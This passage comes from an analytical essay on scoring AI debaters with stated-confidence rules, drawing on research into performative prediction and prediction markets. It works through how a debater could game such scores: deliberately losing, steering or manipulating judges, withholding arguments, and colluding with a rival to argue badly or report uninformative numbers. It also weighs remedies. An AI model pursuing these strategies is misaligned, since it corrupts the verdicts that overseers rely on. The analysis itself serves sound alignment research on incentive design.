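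|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

A debater that moves the judge from 60% to 90% cuts its expected Brier penalty by 0.15, even if it reports honestly both times. Driving the judge down to 10% would cut the penalty by the same amount. Other proper rules have the same problem because they all give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out.

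A debater can make a judge more certain with a good argument or a trick, and the score is the same either way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judges who heard only one side were badly overconfident when they felt surest. Language model judges may be even easier to sway. *Jagged Judges* (2026) put such judges under pressure and found that all of them changed their verdicts at substantial rates, mostly for the worse.

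The confidence score can even reward a debater for losing on purpose. Suppose a debater's best arguments would give it a 60% chance of winning, but it could cut that to 10% by arguing badly. Arguing badly would lower its expected wins by 0.5 and its expected penalty, before weighting, by 0.15. If a win is worth 1 point, arguing badly gives the better total once the weight on the confidence score is above about 3.3. A weight of 10 would nearly stop debaters from exaggerating to win, but it would also give this debater a good reason to lose on purpose.

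### Announcing a bank run

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyze predictions that influence their own outcomes. They count a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after making it.

In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the actual probability becomes

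p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would be honest, because the actual probability of a run would then match the announcement. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, respectively. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The AI therefore scores best by overstating the risk, which frightens customers and makes a run more likely.

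Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if predictions influence outcomes in a smooth but otherwise random way, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports of 0% or 100%. A slightly dishonest report loses almost no accuracy, but it can shift the outcome enough to more than make up for that loss. Honesty stays optimal if the report has no influence, or if shifting the outcome slightly from the honest report brings no gain, as at 50% under the Brier rule.

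### A number that persuades by being seen

A judge who sees a debater's stated confidence may be swayed by the number alone. The table assumes that the number moves the judge by a fixed proportion, that the Brier rule scores the debater, and that the debater earns nothing for winning. The figures in brackets are the judge's resulting chance of saying "wrong".

| Effect on the judge of stating 10 points more | Best report if 60% would be honest | Best report if 80% would be honest |
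|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (60%) | 80% (80%) |
| 1 point | 61% (60%) | 84% (80%) |
| 2 points | 63% (61%) | 90% (82%) |
| 4 points | 80% (68%) | 100% (88%) |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the Brier rule, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the third row, the limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8 points, which equals the gap between the 90% report and the resulting probability of 82%.

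For yes-or-no outcomes, they also found rules that make the gap as small as the organiser likes, but these rules need very uneven stakes. In their example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. If several honest reports are possible, the expert also still has a reason to prefer one of them. With three or more outcomes, such as "wrong", "not wrong" and "undecided", no proper rule can make the gap as small as the organiser likes.

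Paying debaters to win makes the problem worse. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that when a forecaster cares about the decision, no mechanism can guarantee a truthful report. The organiser has to trade off the report's influence on the decision, the budget and the amount of manipulation to tolerate. The Brier rule limits manipulation best in the worst case, although another rule may do better in a particular case.

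The organiser could hide the number from the judge, but the judge wanted it as a guide. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains models to use one another's stated confidence, and cites evidence that people make better joint decisions when they can tell each other how unsure they are. As a compromise, the organiser could show the number to the judge who decides, and score it against the judgment of a second judge who reads the same speeches without it. The debater could still sound certain in the speeches, which both judges read.

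### Profiting only if others are persuaded

Abramowicz has proposed a market designed to reward persuasion, which he calls a deliberative market and first described in a chapter of the book *Information Markets*. A trader's profit depends on the market's forecast some time after the trade. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance that an evaluator will condemn octopus farming, and a trader has thought of a new argument against it. She buys at 50p and publishes the argument. If the price is 70p when her bet pays out, she makes 20p. If she keeps the argument to herself, the price may not move, and she would then earn nothing.

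In Abramowicz's mathematical model, each person makes one forecast and can't trade again. Hanson objected in *Deliberation in Prediction Markets* that this rule drew out the information, rather than the market's structure. He argued that forcing traders to cash out soon after their first trade would encourage them to reveal what they know in almost any market. The rule works only if each trader has just one batch of information and can't pass it privately to a friend, which he thought was usually unrealistic.

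Abramowicz replied in *Deliberative Prediction Markets* with the case of a trader who finds two pieces of information that cancel out. She has no reason to trade in an ordinary market or to tell anyone what she found. Under his design, she could reveal the first piece, profit from the change in price, then reveal the second and profit again. He eventually accepted that the cash-out rule could also lead traders to reveal information, though it might have other flaws. Neither side had experiments showing which design works better.

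In his example, the trader eventually reveals what she knows, but she first profits by leading everyone to a conclusion she knows is one-sided. This is a concern for scoring debaters because if the debate ended before she revealed the second piece of information, the judge would never hear it.

The software developer Chris Hibbert raised a different problem, which Abramowicz acknowledged in his posts for Volokh. People who are confident in their view but don't expect to persuade others in time may stay out of the market. A longtime octopus keeper might stay out, for example, because she can't put her reasons into words.

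In Abramowicz's model, the last person's profit depends on an observed truth, so persuading people of something false eventually becomes unprofitable. *Tell Me Why* (2025) has a similar safeguard. Experts give a supervisor their reasons one at a time, and the organiser pays everyone after the event in question has happened. For a moral claim, the last payment could depend only on somebody's opinion, and the traders would have a reason to influence that opinion.

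Abramowicz noticed that traders in markets that predict decisions may try to influence those decisions, but he saw this as useful. A trader can write an argument for one option and bet on it just before publishing, which gives the decision-maker free research. Traders may also be able to move a price without a good argument. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that manipulation can affect prices in the long run as well as briefly, partly because other traders learn from the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines traders who push the price of an asset because their bets depend on it. This takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative. Debaters who pushed judges to improve their own scores could likewise make the verdicts less informative.

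### Judges who never saw the debate

One remedy is to score the debater against people it can't reach. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an AI that only answers questions. On a few occasions, chosen at random, nobody reads the AI's answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The AI gets no reward the rest of the time, so it does best to answer as if nobody will read its answer.

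An organiser could adapt the idea by withholding one debate in ten. Fresh judges would study octopus farming without the speeches or the stated confidence, and only their verdicts would affect the debater's score. They must not hear another debater make the same case instead, because the first debater could anticipate those arguments and predict their effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar warning about putting the same question to a second AI.

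The drawback is that the debater's reported number no longer describes the judges who heard the debate. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, if the network published a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned to predict unpublished cases almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong. Similarly, if 50% of judges who haven't heard the debate would condemn octopus farming, but 80% would do so after a good debate, the debater should report 50%.

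### Sealed reports and separate predictors

The organiser could instead collect the debater's number before the debate and keep it sealed until the verdict. The number then can't sway the judge, but it gives the debater a stake in the result. A debater that reported an 80% chance of "wrong" has a reason to argue for that verdict, whatever it believed when it reported. One that reported 10% has a reason to argue against it, even if "wrong" is its assigned side.

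Sealing works better if a separate model makes the prediction. It reads the finished speeches and forecasts the verdict, and the judge doesn't see the forecast until after ruling. Because the model can't affect the speeches or the verdict, an ordinary scoring rule is enough to reward honest forecasts. The debaters still try to persuade the judge, but only to win. The organiser gets an outsider's forecast of the ruling but loses the debaters' own reports of their confidence.

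How the organiser trains the predictor also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training can settle on honest predictions if each round treats the outcomes as fixed, instead of rewarding the model for changing them. They get a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has only a small effect on the price.

A predictor that advises on a choice can still steer it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a highway where traffic is hard to predict. A forecaster can falsely warn of a terrible jam there, so that drivers take a more predictable route. The forecast for the second route then scores well, and nobody tests the false warning. An organiser who asked a model which of several arguments the judge should hear would face the same risk.

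### Subtracting another forecast's score

Giving the debater credit only for beating a baseline forecast seems fairer, since it would no longer get credit for predicting an easy case. The baseline could be the judge's opinion before the debate, which Carro and colleagues recorded from some of their model judges in the 2026 study. If the baseline is b and the debater honestly reports v, it can expect to beat the baseline by (v − b)² under the Brier rule.

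The v(1 − v) term is gone, but the debater now gains by moving the judge away from the baseline. If the judge starts at 60%, the debater's expected gain is 0.09 for moving the judge to 90% and 0.25 for moving the judge to 10%. A debater that leaves the judge at 60% gains nothing, no matter how accurate its report is.

The subtraction works if the other forecast comes from a rival who knows as much as the debater. The rival then also reports v, so both expect a score of zero whether the judge is at 10%, 60% or 90%. Hudson studies this kind of zero-sum scoring for advisers who predict the results of different actions before someone chooses between them. If all the advisers know the true probabilities, they have no reason to steer the choice, and at least one way of choosing always leads to the preferred action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only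 zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

In Hudson's simulations, a model took into account how its predictions would affect a decision-maker. With ordinary scoring, it became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, because it steered the decision towards predictable results. Zero-sum scoring against a slightly altered copy of the model prevented this. It also stopped the steering in models that had already learned it, faster than training them where steering was impossible. The simulated world had only eight actions and eight outcomes, far fewer than the possible speeches in a debate.

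Debaters don't meet the condition of equal knowledge, because each knows its own plans. Suppose the rival expects the judge to end at 60%, but the debater has a surprise argument that will move the judge to 90%. The debater can expect a gain of 0.09, so it has a reason to keep good arguments secret until the reports are in. Two outside predictors that read the same finished speeches would avoid this problem.

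### Running the debate twice

Boeken and colleagues suggest another way to remove the reward for one-sided outcomes, which is to estimate the unavoidable part of the penalty from repeated outcomes and subtract it. With two verdicts, y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", their formula simplifies to a penalty of

(r − y₁)(r − y₂),

where r is the debater's report. If r is 60%, the penalty is 0.16 when both judges say "wrong" and 0.36 when neither does. When they disagree, the debater earns 0.24 instead. If each judge has a 60% chance of saying "wrong", these average to exactly zero. An honest report of 90% also averages zero when the chance is 90%, so the debater gains nothing by making the judges one-sided. Reporting 70% when the chance is 60% adds an average penalty of 0.01, the same as under the ordinary Brier rule.

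The organiser would have to run the debate twice from the start, with a different judge each time. If both judges watched the same debate, they would react to the same lucky or unlucky speeches, and the debater would gain by making the effect of its speeches more predictable. The judges also mustn't confer, because if they always agreed, the formula would turn back into the Brier rule and again reward one-sidedness. This method doubles the amount of judging, and individual scores vary so much that the organiser would need many debates to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

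### Debaters that cooperate

Debaters who compete only to win have a reason to expose each other's tricks. But if they get separate confidence scores, both do better when the judge is easy to predict, which gives them a common interest.

Suppose two debaters argue the octopus claim twice, swapping sides in between. If both try their best, the side arguing "wrong" has a 60% chance of winning, so each debater expects one win and total penalties of 0.48. They could instead agree that whoever defends octopus farming will argue badly, which raises the other side's chance to 90%. Each would still expect one win, but total penalties of only 0.18. The judge would hear a weak defence both times and might conclude that no better one existed. Two copies of one model might reach this arrangement without communicating, because each could work out what the other would do.

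Zero-sum scoring removes the joint gain because the debaters' confidence scores always add up to zero. But the debaters could still agree to always report 50%. Each would then score zero, so they would lose nothing by giving the organiser no information. A debater that broke the agreement and reported honestly would gain 0.01 on average when the judge had a 60% chance of saying "wrong", and 0.16 when the chance was 90%. That reward might be enough to undo the agreement if the organiser trained each debater only on its own score.
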